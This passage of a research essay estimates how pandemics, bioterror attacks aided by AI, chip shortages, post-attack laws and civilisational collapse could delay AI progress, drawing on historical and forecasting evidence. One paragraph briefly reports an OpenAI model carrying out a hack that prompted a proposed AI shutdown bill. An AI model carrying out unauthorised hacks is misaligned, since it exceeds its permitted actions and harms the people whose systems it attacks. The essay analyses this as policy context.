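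The argument is weaker for groups that want mass death for its own sake, as Aum did, and for weak states that want a deterrent. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. States already have specialists, so AI would help them less than it would help a lone attacker.

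The disagreement about AI is mostly about whether it can give people the skill to make biological weapons. In a 2014 book that Clancy cites, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the main obstacle to these weapons had been the difficulty of the research. Sceptics think much of that difficulty lies in practical experience that no chatbot can pass on, and the trial supports them. People who expect a sharp rise in the risk reply that AI is becoming able to supply the missing expertise, and that even if only a small share of people gain the ability, they could include someone dangerous.

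*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk under this second view. It assumes that AI gives an additional 10% of science graduates the technical ability to cause an epidemic and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would cause an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates. However, the result depends on the 10% assumption, and the mid-2025 models in the trial produced no measurable increase.

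Precautions could cancel most of the rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts an advanced skill in virology. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. One version of the question also assumed the most capable models would stay proprietary, since developers can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and modify.

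A yearly chance of 0.2% to 0.3% is a reasonable estimate for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It combines the judgement of well over a hundred forecasters, and the median fell when they saw experimental evidence. Someone who thinks the models of 2026 have overtaken that evidence could defend 1% or more. The choice matters even for short timelines:

| Yearly chance | Over 3 years | Over 14 years | Over 30 years |
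|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, forecasters after the trial | 0.6% | 3% | 6% |
| 1.0%, lone attackers with AI's help | 3% | 13% | 26% |
| 1.5%, experts if AI matches top virologists | 4% | 19% | 36% |

Most of these epidemics would be too small to delay AI by much. COVID-19 killed millions of people, far more than the 100,000 in the forecasts. The superforecasters' rate of 0.06% a year for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity gives a chance of about 0.2% over three years and 2% over thirty.

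## How a pandemic would slow research and industry

A pandemic could delay AI by keeping skilled workers at home, closing laboratories and factories, interrupting trade and diverting money to the emergency. COVID-19 did all of these to some extent, but the working time researchers lost probably delayed AI by no more than about two weeks. A much deadlier disease could do more damage by keeping people away from power stations and chip factories. Even a biological attack that killed few people could lead to a law that halts AI research.

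### Scientists' lost working time

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,535 senior scientists in the United States and Europe in April 2020. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Research time fell most, by 24%, while teaching time fell by only 2%. The change in research time varied widely, and 21% of the scientists were spending more time on research than before.

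During the COVID-19 pandemic, biologists, biochemists and chemists lost 30% to 40% of their research time. Computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and economists lost the least, and losses differed as much as fourfold between fields. In a survey of 797 early-career researchers, *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, 56% of physical scientists had less time for research, compared with 22% of mathematicians, although only 27 mathematicians answered. About 80% of clinical trials stopped or ran into trouble, according to an American health official cited in *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*.

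Computer scientists lost less research time because they could reach their equipment from home. A biologist shut out of a laboratory may lose cell cultures that took months to grow, but a program can resume where it stopped. Working from home did not help with childcare, and research time fell about 16 percentage points more for scientists with a child under five than for similar colleagues without one.

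*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up survey, found that scientists' working hours had almost recovered by January 2021. But scientists who did not work on COVID-19 had started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, or about one fewer each. The decline was similar across fields, including computer science. Gao and colleagues suspect that it happened because people had fewer chances to meet and form new ideas. The figures come from scientists who chose to answer, and they can't show how good the missing projects would have been.

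Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough idea of what this cost AI. If AI researchers lost 10% of their research time, software progress would have run at

0.9^0.55 = 0.94

or 6% below its normal pace. Software accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, so a full year at that pace would cause a delay of about two weeks. If the missing projects mattered as much as a 36% loss of labour for a year, the delay would have been about seven weeks. That is probably too high for AI, because Gao and colleagues surveyed universities and other non-profit institutions, while companies were training most of the leading models.

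### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The pandemic also contributed to a long shortage of computer chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) attributes the shortage to several causes. Manufacturers were already struggling to get equipment for making older kinds of chips, and electric cars and 5G networks were raising demand. Then people working from home bought more electronics, while fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 closures interrupted production.

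Chip buyers' median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Fabs had been running at more than 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, so they could add little output without building new ones. The median buyer's stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than five, so closing a fab for two or three weeks could shut a car factory on another continent.

In early 2022, most chip executives expected the shortage to last until at least the second half of the year, and some products faced delays into 2023 and 2024, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. Demand for computers and phones fell late in 2022, which left some chipmakers with a surplus, but carmakers were still short of certain chips in 2023.

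World chip production did not fall during this time. The industry shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips in 2021, and the shortage arose because buyers wanted even more. It was worst for older designs, such as the controllers in cars and medical devices, whereas Nvidia's main AI chip of the period, the A100, came from one of TSMC's more advanced production lines. The shortage may still have delayed some data centres, because AI servers also need cheap power chips, and a missing part that costs less than a dollar can hold up a whole product.

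### AI compute and new models during the pandemic

Nvidia's data centre revenue rose from $3 billion in the year to January 2020 to $15 billion in the year to January 2023. Part of the increase came from buying Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, in April 2020. But revenue more than doubled in the two years to January 2023, after the purchase.

The compute used to train the largest models grew quickly too:

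| Model | Developer | Announced | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, almost the same as the long-run trend implied by Ho and colleagues' figures. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so this rate relies on an estimate by Epoch AI. Growth was slower from GPT-3 to PaLM, at only about threefold a year. The pandemic might explain this, but GPT-3 was such a large jump that other developers would have needed time to match it anyway.

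These dates don't rule out a short delay. If the pandemic delayed GPT-4 by three months, training compute would have grown 5.2-fold a year without the delay, which is also a plausible rate. A delay of a year or more is much harder to believe, because growth without it would have been far above the trend.

AI also kept its funding during COVID-19. Central banks cut interest rates to near zero, and people stuck at home spent more on the online services of the companies funding AI. World trade in goods fell by about 5% in 2020 and more than recovered in 2021. A deadlier pandemic might not bring the same boom, since governments could need the money, factories and computers for the emergency.

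### When essential workers stay home

COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of humanity in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate. Most of the people who ran power stations, chip factories and data centres kept going to work, but they might not if the disease were ten times as deadly.

Illness alone keeps relatively few workers at home at any one time. If 30% of workers fall ill during a twelve-week wave and each misses two weeks, an average of 5% are absent at any time. Fear and family duties can keep away many more. American planning guidance from 2006 told employers to prepare for up to 40% of staff to be absent at the peak of a wave. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, mainly because people were afraid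 of infection. This happened even though far fewer people caught Ebola than later caught COVID-19.

Mulhall and colleagues studied whether the United States could protect its most important workers from a very deadly and very contagious virus. They estimated that about 27 million people do in-person work that society can't function without. These workers would need 33 million reusable respirators in the first three months, because disposable masks would not protect most of them well enough. Public stockpiles hold about 1.5 million, and the total including those held by manufacturers, shops and private employers is 7.1 million. The estimates are uncertain, but even the high end of the range for supply, 12 million, is below the low end for demand, 16 million.

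AI companies could cheaply protect their own staff with reusable respirators. Mulhall and colleagues put the price of a basic one at $25 to $50, so two for each of 500 data centre workers would cost at most $50,000. The companies would have to buy the respirators before a pandemic, since governments would probably seize or ration supplies in an emergency. The companies would also depend on electricity workers they don't employ.

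Power companies are especially vulnerable to losing control-room staff, who work close together and need special training. A single infection can send a whole shift into quarantine, and without good planning a company could run out of these staff within a few weeks. Other work also has to be done on site. Repair crews have to visit broken power lines, and nuclear plants bring in hundreds of specialists to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Chip factories need engineers to maintain the machines and drivers to deliver gases and chemicals, and data centres need technicians to replace failed parts and look after the cooling.

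Companies can keep some of this work going by housing staff on site. New York's grid operator did so with its control-room staff in spring 2020. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, kept its Wuhan fab running through the city's lockdown with special government permission. Isolation can work for weeks or months, but the workers in these cases had good reason to expect that they and their families would survive. People might refuse to leave their families during a much deadlier outbreak.

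### How long machines run without people

An AI data centre could probably keep running for some time without technicians if it had power and cooling. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and only three required major intervention by staff.

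About 220 of the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, 9% of the chips would fail in a year if every fault were permanent. Each server held eight chips, so if one failed chip disabled the whole server, about half the servers would be out of use after a year. Many faults disappear after a restart, so this estimate is pessimistic.

Power is likely to fail much sooner. A data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for one to three days, and Mulhall and colleagues warn that operators without priority contracts might not get more after a catastrophe. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for well over a year, but its owner would have to shut it down if no qualified operators were available. Failures can also spread, because if homes lose water and electricity, more people get infected and fewer workers are left to restore the supply.

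A chip factory would be harder to leave unattended than a data centre, because its machines need frequent adjustment and a steady supply of materials. If it shut down, it could also take weeks to restart. NXP's Austin factories took that long after the 2021 storm, even with healthy staff available to repair them.

Suppose that a deadly pandemic stopped half of all AI researchers from working for a year, and that no new chips arrived in that time. Greenblatt's formula gives a 32% slowdown in software progress from the loss of labour and a further 18% from the lack of new compute:

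software pace = 0.68 × 0.82 = 0.56

progress made in the year = 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.37

A year of pandemic disruption would set AI back about seven and a half months if the data centres kept running. A power failure that stopped them all would delay AI by the full length of the outage. Superforecasters consider an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of humanity so unlikely that the risk of a seven-and-a-half-month delay would add only about four days to the expected date of a technology thirty years away.

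Deaths among researchers would slow research less than absences would, unless the disease were extraordinarily lethal. Losing 1% of researchers would slow software progress by about half a percent, and losing 10% would slow it by 6%. If nobody replaced them, the 10% loss would lengthen fourteen years of work by about six months. The loss could be worse in small specialities, such as servicing the machines that print advanced chips, where a few experts may know things that nobody has written down.

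### Whether AI researchers make progress more robust

As AI takes over more of the research, sickness matters less and a loss of chips or power matters more. Suppose that AI did 80% of the labour in AI research and could fully replace the people it worked with. Greenblatt's formula would then give these results:

| Loss | If people do all the work | If AI does 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people are absent | 32% slower | 6% slower |
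| Half of the compute is lost | 27% slower | 45% slower |

Losing compute does more harm in the second case because it removes AI workers as well as experiments. The 6% figure is optimistic if everything else has to wait for a few human decisions. Until robots can replace failed chips and repair pumps, progress will depend on technicians who have to work on site.

### Rules after the anthrax letters

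An attack could delay AI through politics even if it made very few people ill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and led to lasting controls on research. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) explains that American laboratories previously had to register only if they sent or received certain dangerous pathogens, so the government's records were probably incomplete when the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax.

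The USA PATRIOT Act became law on 26 October 2001, three weeks after the first anthrax death, though it was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September. Under the act, possessing dangerous biological agents without a peaceful purpose became a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The act also barred several groups, including people charged with serious crimes, from working with listed agents. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register the listed agents they held, keep them secure and submit the names of staff for security checks. By the end of 2012 the rules covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

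Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined papers on anthrax and Ebola to see how the laws had affected research. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold. According to Morse, the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3. But American scientists did not leave the field in large numbers, and they kept collaborating with one another.

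The government was also spending more on this research, Graber notes in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, and the field as a whole grew. Some of the fall in papers per dollar may reflect this rapid growth, since new laboratories take years to produce results. Other countries tightened their rules too. France's were among the strictest and included criminal penalties, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*.

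If similar rules doubled the cost of AI research, investment that was growing by 66% a year would buy what it would otherwise have bought 1.4 years earlier:

ln 2 / ln 1.66 = 1.4 years

AI would be delayed by five to eight months. This is close to an upper limit, because AI companies spend most of their money on chips and power, which security checks would not make more expensive.

Governments have sometimes paused research as well as adding rules. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the United States stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. It covered few projects, so it is better evidence of how long a halt can last than of how widely one could apply.

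### Whether an attack aided by AI could halt AI by law

Politicians have already drafted laws that they could pass after an attack. In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The group proposed it after an OpenAI model carried out a hack (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

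Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the shutdown bill and the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An attack that killed thousands of people with AI's help could give such bills the votes they lack. Enforcing a halt on a few large AI companies would also be easier than policing more than 400 pathogen laboratories.

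*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) outlines a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan in case world leaders do not act until AI has already done substantial harm. Under this plan, governments would deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a halt would follow. Congress was still far from agreeing on AI safeguards in September, and President Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Before the elections he threatened to veto anything Democrats passed, although Giella (2026) notes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. The bill prompted by the hack has not yet become law.

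Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, describes a similar lack of action on biology. AI companies signed an accord with Trump in October that covers biosecurity, but it is voluntary and lets them decide when a risk is serious enough to act on (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). A Senate bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA has not moved since January. Panjabi argues that governments should agree in advance on warning signs and a response to each. The measures he suggests, such as outside testing of models and wider DNA screening, would all let AI development continue.

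A disaster might speed up the race to release advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies that must choose between releasing first and following a rival. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so a greater fear of one would not affect the choice. A company that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's would have more reason to hurry. The model allows for an exception if the disaster is bad enough for governments to make companies pay for the harm they cause. A biological attack could have this effect, because investigators might be able to trace the help the attackers received to one company's AI.

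An effective halt would also be difficult to design. *The Closing Window* points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. People who had already copied a model could therefore keep running it after the company shut down its service. A halt longer than a few months would probably need limits on research as well as compute, and it would need other countries to join. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it could cause a long delay alone, but fear of losing its lead to China would be a strong reason to resume.

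A small attack would most likely lead to tighter control of biological research and of access to AI models. A halt becomes more plausible if many people die and there is clear evidence that AI helped. Evidence of how an attack was carried out might emerge slowly, as it did after the 1984 attack in Oregon.

Forecasts of epidemics that kill 100,000 people are a poor guide to this political risk, because five deaths were enough to change the law in 2001. One fatal attack in 42 years is a rate of about 2.4% a year. If one in ten such attacks led to a one-year halt of AI development, the expected delay would be about three days over three years of work and twelve days over fourteen years. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and AI could make attacks more frequent.

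## What past catastrophes did to invention

Disasters have often sped up invention when they left governments, laboratories and factories intact. American technology advanced unusually fast during the Great Depression, and research for the Second World War helped create the electronic computer. Disasters that drove scientists away harmed research for decades. Estimates of how long industry would take to return after a worldwide collapse range from a century to more than 30,000 years.

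### Kurzweil's unbroken curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that shocks hardly affect technology. His best-known chart shows how much computing a dollar could buy since the 1890 American census. In *Transcendent Man LIVE*, a recorded conversation, he describes the line as smooth and predictable through two world wars, the Cold War, the Great Depression and a recent recession. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) draws the same conclusion from a similar chart and calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that booms and slumps do not affect it.

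Kurzweil's chart has a logarithmic scale, which makes delays hard to see. Each gridline stands for 100,000 times as much computing per dollar as the one below it. If computing per dollar normally grows at a rate of *g* a year and progress stops for *D* years, the line ends up lower by

share of the gap between gridlines = *D* × log(1 + *g*) / log(100,000)

If the amount of computing that money buys normally grows by 50% a year, a five-year halt would leave buyers with just over an eighth of what they would otherwise get, but it would lower the line on the chart by only 18% of the gap between two gridlines. A twenty-year halt would lower the line by 70% of that gap, so the chart is good evidence against delays that long.

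Progress in computing was also less steady than it looks. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that the economist William Nordhaus's estimates show computing per dollar growing by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80% a year after 1980. After ten years, the faster rate gives about 26 times as much computing per dollar as the slower one. The slow period began before the oil shocks, so they can't explain all of it. Rik Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracked the prices of ordinary computer parts and found that improvement had slowed dramatically by 2021.

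Estimates of computing progress before 1940 depend heavily on which machines and measures a researcher chooses. In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec found a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, or 19% a year. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* found "a major break in the trend around World War II". An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, put the gain over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or 2.3% a year. If Nordhaus is right, computing was improving so slowly in the 1930s that the Depression had little progress to interrupt.

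The chart also suffers from survivorship bias, because it shows only some of the best machines of each period and omits any that were never built. In 1942 John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry abandoned an early electronic computer in Iowa to do war work. The next year, bombs destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin. Other machines existed only because of the war, including one on the chart that helped to break Germany's Enigma cipher. A smooth line can therefore hide large losses and gains that roughly cancelled out.

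### The Great Depression

The economic historian Alexander Field called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States. He measured total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. Outside farming, it grew by about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% in the 25 years after 1948.

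Field gives several reasons for this. Governments built a national road network, which let trucks and railways share the work of moving goods. Manufacturers expanded their research staffs from about 6,300 people in 1927 to 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940. The railways had large debts and little traffic, so they learned to run with fewer workers and locomotives.

Some of the gains came from putting older inventions to wider use, so high productivity growth does not prove that people were inventing more. Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti compared American regions during the Depression and found that independent inventors applied for far fewer patents where the crisis was worst, mostly because they could no longer borrow money. Large companies in the same regions produced more inventions than before. A depression today might ruin small AI companies while the largest ones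 hired their staff.

### Wartime research

In 1941 the US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development to organise research for the war. The office signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities, and government research spending rose to between ten and a hundred times its previous level. The results included better radar, new treatments for malaria and the mass production of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had discovered in 1928.

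Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places that had received many wartime contracts in a technology produced more patents in it for decades afterwards. The war therefore helped to create the technology centres of the postwar economy, in addition to bringing forward a few inventions.

The war probably explains much of the break that Nordhaus found in computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Engineers already had the vacuum tubes they needed, but few customers before the war would have paid for such a large and unproven machine.

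### Expensive energy and COVID-19 vaccines

Smaller shocks can also direct invention towards a particular problem. When higher prices cause this, economists call it induced innovation. In a 2002 study of American patents from 1970 to 1994, David Popp found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased patenting in energy technologies by about 3.5%. More than half of the increase came within five years. At the same rate, a lasting doubling of energy prices would increase such patenting by about 28%.

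COVID-19 vaccines are the fastest recent example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Governments promised to buy doses in advance and paid companies to build production lines before trials had finished. But scientists had been working on the underlying mRNA technology for decades, so the emergency mainly sped up the last stage.

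### What emergencies displaced

In all these cases, the organisations that did the research survived and someone could pay for it. The wartime and vaccine programmes also had a clear target, which made it easier for governments to choose projects and judge the results. The 1930s fit this description least well, since companies rather than the government paid for most of the laboratories and worked on many different products.

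Wartime projects took money and people away from other work. American companies began commercial television broadcasts in July 1941, but the government stopped production of television sets in 1942 and did not allow it again until 1945. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, estimated that about 150,000 fewer students had earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology because of the war. Field found that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948, partly because factories had to switch to unfamiliar products and then back again.

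The government also ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the war, and Gross found that this reduced later inventions that built on them. Popp and Richard Newell found a milder effect in energy research, where companies that patented more in alternative energy patented less in other fields.

A disaster would therefore be most likely to speed up AI if governments thought AI would help them deal with it. A war between major powers could speed up AI in this way. A pandemic or a fuel shortage might instead divert scientists and computers to medicine or energy, as COVID-19 drew many biologists away from their usual work.

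### Lost scientists and lost buildings

The United States kept its universities and laboratories intact during World War II, but Germany did not. Fabian Waldinger compared the effects of two kinds of loss on German and Austrian science departments. The Nazis dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing destroyed buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced research output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from losing scientists was still visible decades later.

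Waldinger's results suggest that a disaster does more lasting harm by killing or scattering researchers than by destroying equipment. But the departments Waldinger studied depended much less on equipment than AI research does, so losing chips would probably slow AI research more than losing equipment slowed those departments.

Research can also decline when a state fails without a war. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russian research spending fell by about three quarters within a few years, and the number of people working in research roughly halved over the decade. Many scientists emigrated or found other work. A fund set up by the financier George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Ina Ganguli found that the grant more than doubled the publications of scientists who narrowly qualified and made them more likely to stay in science. Nobody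 could provide such grants if the whole world were in the same position.

### Recovery from past collapses

Societies have taken from ten years to more than a thousand to recover from the worst disasters. A Happier World, a video series summarising the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes several cases. The table also includes the loss of writing in Greece at the end of the Bronze Age and the loss of Roman concrete.

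| Disaster | Loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | 140,000 people dead, 90% of buildings damaged | Population: 10 years |
| Black Death, 14th century | A quarter to half of Europeans | Population: 200 years |
| Bronze Age collapse, about 1200 BC | Writing in Greece | Writing: about 400 years |
| Fall of Rome, 5th century | Most of the city's population | Population: 1,400 years |
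| Fall of Rome, 5th century | The skill of building in concrete | Concrete: about 1,300 years |

Hiroshima is a poor guide to a worldwide collapse because it received food, materials and workers from the rest of Japan. The Black Death is a better guide because it struck most of Europe within a few years, and it did little lasting harm to technology. But medieval farmers and craftsmen could train replacements locally, whereas a modern chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. The figure for the city of Rome overstates the decline in technology because other cities, such as Constantinople, preserved many Roman skills.

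Florian Jehn's review of archaeological research on past declines, Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?*, describes a study that used radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to estimate how populations rose and fell over 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered frequent declines recovered faster, which worries Jehn because modern civilisation has little experience of collapse.

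### Estimates for a worldwide collapse

No recorded disaster has killed more than about a fifth of humanity, so anyone estimating recovery from a larger one has to extrapolate. Luisa Rodriguez tried this in research from 2019 and 2020. She assumed a very bad case in which survivors lost industry and farming and had to live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly in a suitable climate, because it arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age.

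Industry is harder to predict because it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think that ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close and was merely unlucky. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that encouraged invention. Rodriguez represents this uncertainty with a waiting time:

chance that industry has returned after *t* years = 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*)

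Here *m* is the average wait if survivors had no help from the past. Her best guess for it is 10,000 years, which gives a 5% chance of recovery within 500 years and a 95% chance within 30,000. In a pessimistic version, *m* is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster a second industrial revolution would be:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
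| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| **Combined** | **About 3 to 90 times** |

Dividing the average waits by these factors gives 100 to 3,700 years in the best-guess case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one. The factor for institutions and values affects the result most, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, the best-guess range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her ranges also leave out how much the wait could vary around its average, so the true uncertainty is wider.

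Surviving books are a strong reason for optimism. The world has 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. But some skills are hard to learn from books, and small populations tend to lose them because few pupils become better than their teachers. People in the Pacific's Torres Islands lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded.

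Jehn reached a similar figure by adding up how long each stage took in the past. He allows about 2,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 to build a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to industrialise. China took only about 50 years to cut the share of its workers in farming from 80% to 25%, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised.

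Brian Tomasik's essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) includes a longer estimate from the economist Robin Hanson.

| Estimate | Starting point | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|
| A Happier World | 80 million survivors with books and tools | Possibly centuries |
| Rodriguez, best guess | Hunting and gathering, with books and ruins | 100–3,700 |
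| Rodriguez, pessimistic | Hunting and gathering, with books and ruins | 1,000–33,000 |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering, in good conditions | 3,400–8,500 |
| Hanson | Survivors who innovate as fast as early farmers | Up to 20,000 |

Even the shortest of these delays would push transformative AI beyond any date in current forecasts. Delays this long also distort the average arrival date, even when they are unlikely. If a collapse had a 0.01% chance each year and delayed technology by 2,000 years, it would add six years to the average arrival date of a technology thirty years away, although the chance of a collapse in that time would be only 0.3%.

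### Coal and oil for a second industrial revolution

Fuel depletion is unlikely to cause a collapse by itself, but it could slow recovery from one. If a pandemic or a climate disaster destroyed modern industry, survivors would have to rebuild it without the fuel that was easiest to reach, because earlier generations had already burned it.

Britain's first steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. They wasted most of their fuel, but this hardly mattered at a mine, where coal was almost free. The engines let miners dig deeper, and the extra coal paid for better engines. The oil industry also began with deposits that were easy to reach. Edwin Drake's well in Pennsylvania struck oil at 21 metres in 1859. Today's shale wells run for kilometres underground, and a society without advanced industry could not drill them.

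Lewis Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, considers what would happen if no accessible fuel were left. The main problem is heat, which people need to smelt metal and to make glass, cement and artificial fertiliser. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization from Scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

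In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell was more hopeful about the world as it is now. He thinks survivors would struggle to find oil, but that plenty of coal remains near the surface. Rodriguez points out that one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. The mine relies on huge machines, so survivors would extract far less at first, but they would also need far less.

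Charcoal could replace some of the coal, as it already does in part of Brazil's steel industry, but it requires a lot of land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales in 1850 would have taken 48 million acres of woodland, about 1.3 times the two countries' total area. If 80 million survivors used as much energy per person, they would need roughly 210 million acres, or 2% of the world's present forests. They would have enough wood at first, although moving it to the furnaces would be hard. If their demand then grew by 2% a year, it would exceed what all the world's present forests could supply in a little under 200 years.

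They would therefore need other energy sources within that time. Dartnell suggests water wheels and windmills that drive simple generators, and mirrors that concentrate sunlight to make steam. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which then produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is more than half of an average American's total energy use. Modern solar panels would be much harder to make, because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips.

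Survivors would find metal more easily than people did the first time, because they could collect it from buildings and vehicles and melt it down. Dartnell notes that even badly corroded steel would still serve as rich ore a thousand years later.

MacAskill concludes that people should stop burning coal partly so that some remains for survivors of a future collapse. He also proposed that donors buy a coal mine and close it. Halstead (2022) found in *Should we buy coal mines?* that buying and closing one of the 30 largest American mines would cost more than $500 million, and that federal rules would often make it illegal to leave the coal unmined. A commenter on the post estimated a 2% chance of a collapse and a 5% chance that industry would then never return, for a combined risk of 0.1%. The commenter guessed that doubling the remaining fossil fuels would reduce this risk by only a twentieth.

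These writers mostly agree that industry would probably return, but they did not reach that view independently. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, and both contributed to MacAskill's book. Rodriguez now considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she did in 2020, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years.

### Whether a disaster would make AI safer

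Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risk, thinks that a collapse with no recovery is unlikely but possible. In a comment on a video by A Happier World, he argues that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. They could be much worse than today's.

Tomasik makes a related argument about AI in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Most catastrophes would leave many people alive but make war more likely. War tends to speed up military technology and makes governments more willing to take risks and less willing to cooperate. A country that feared its enemy would build AGI first might therefore skip precautions. Tomasik guesses that such a race could turn out anywhere from 10% to ten times worse than a slow, cautious approach.

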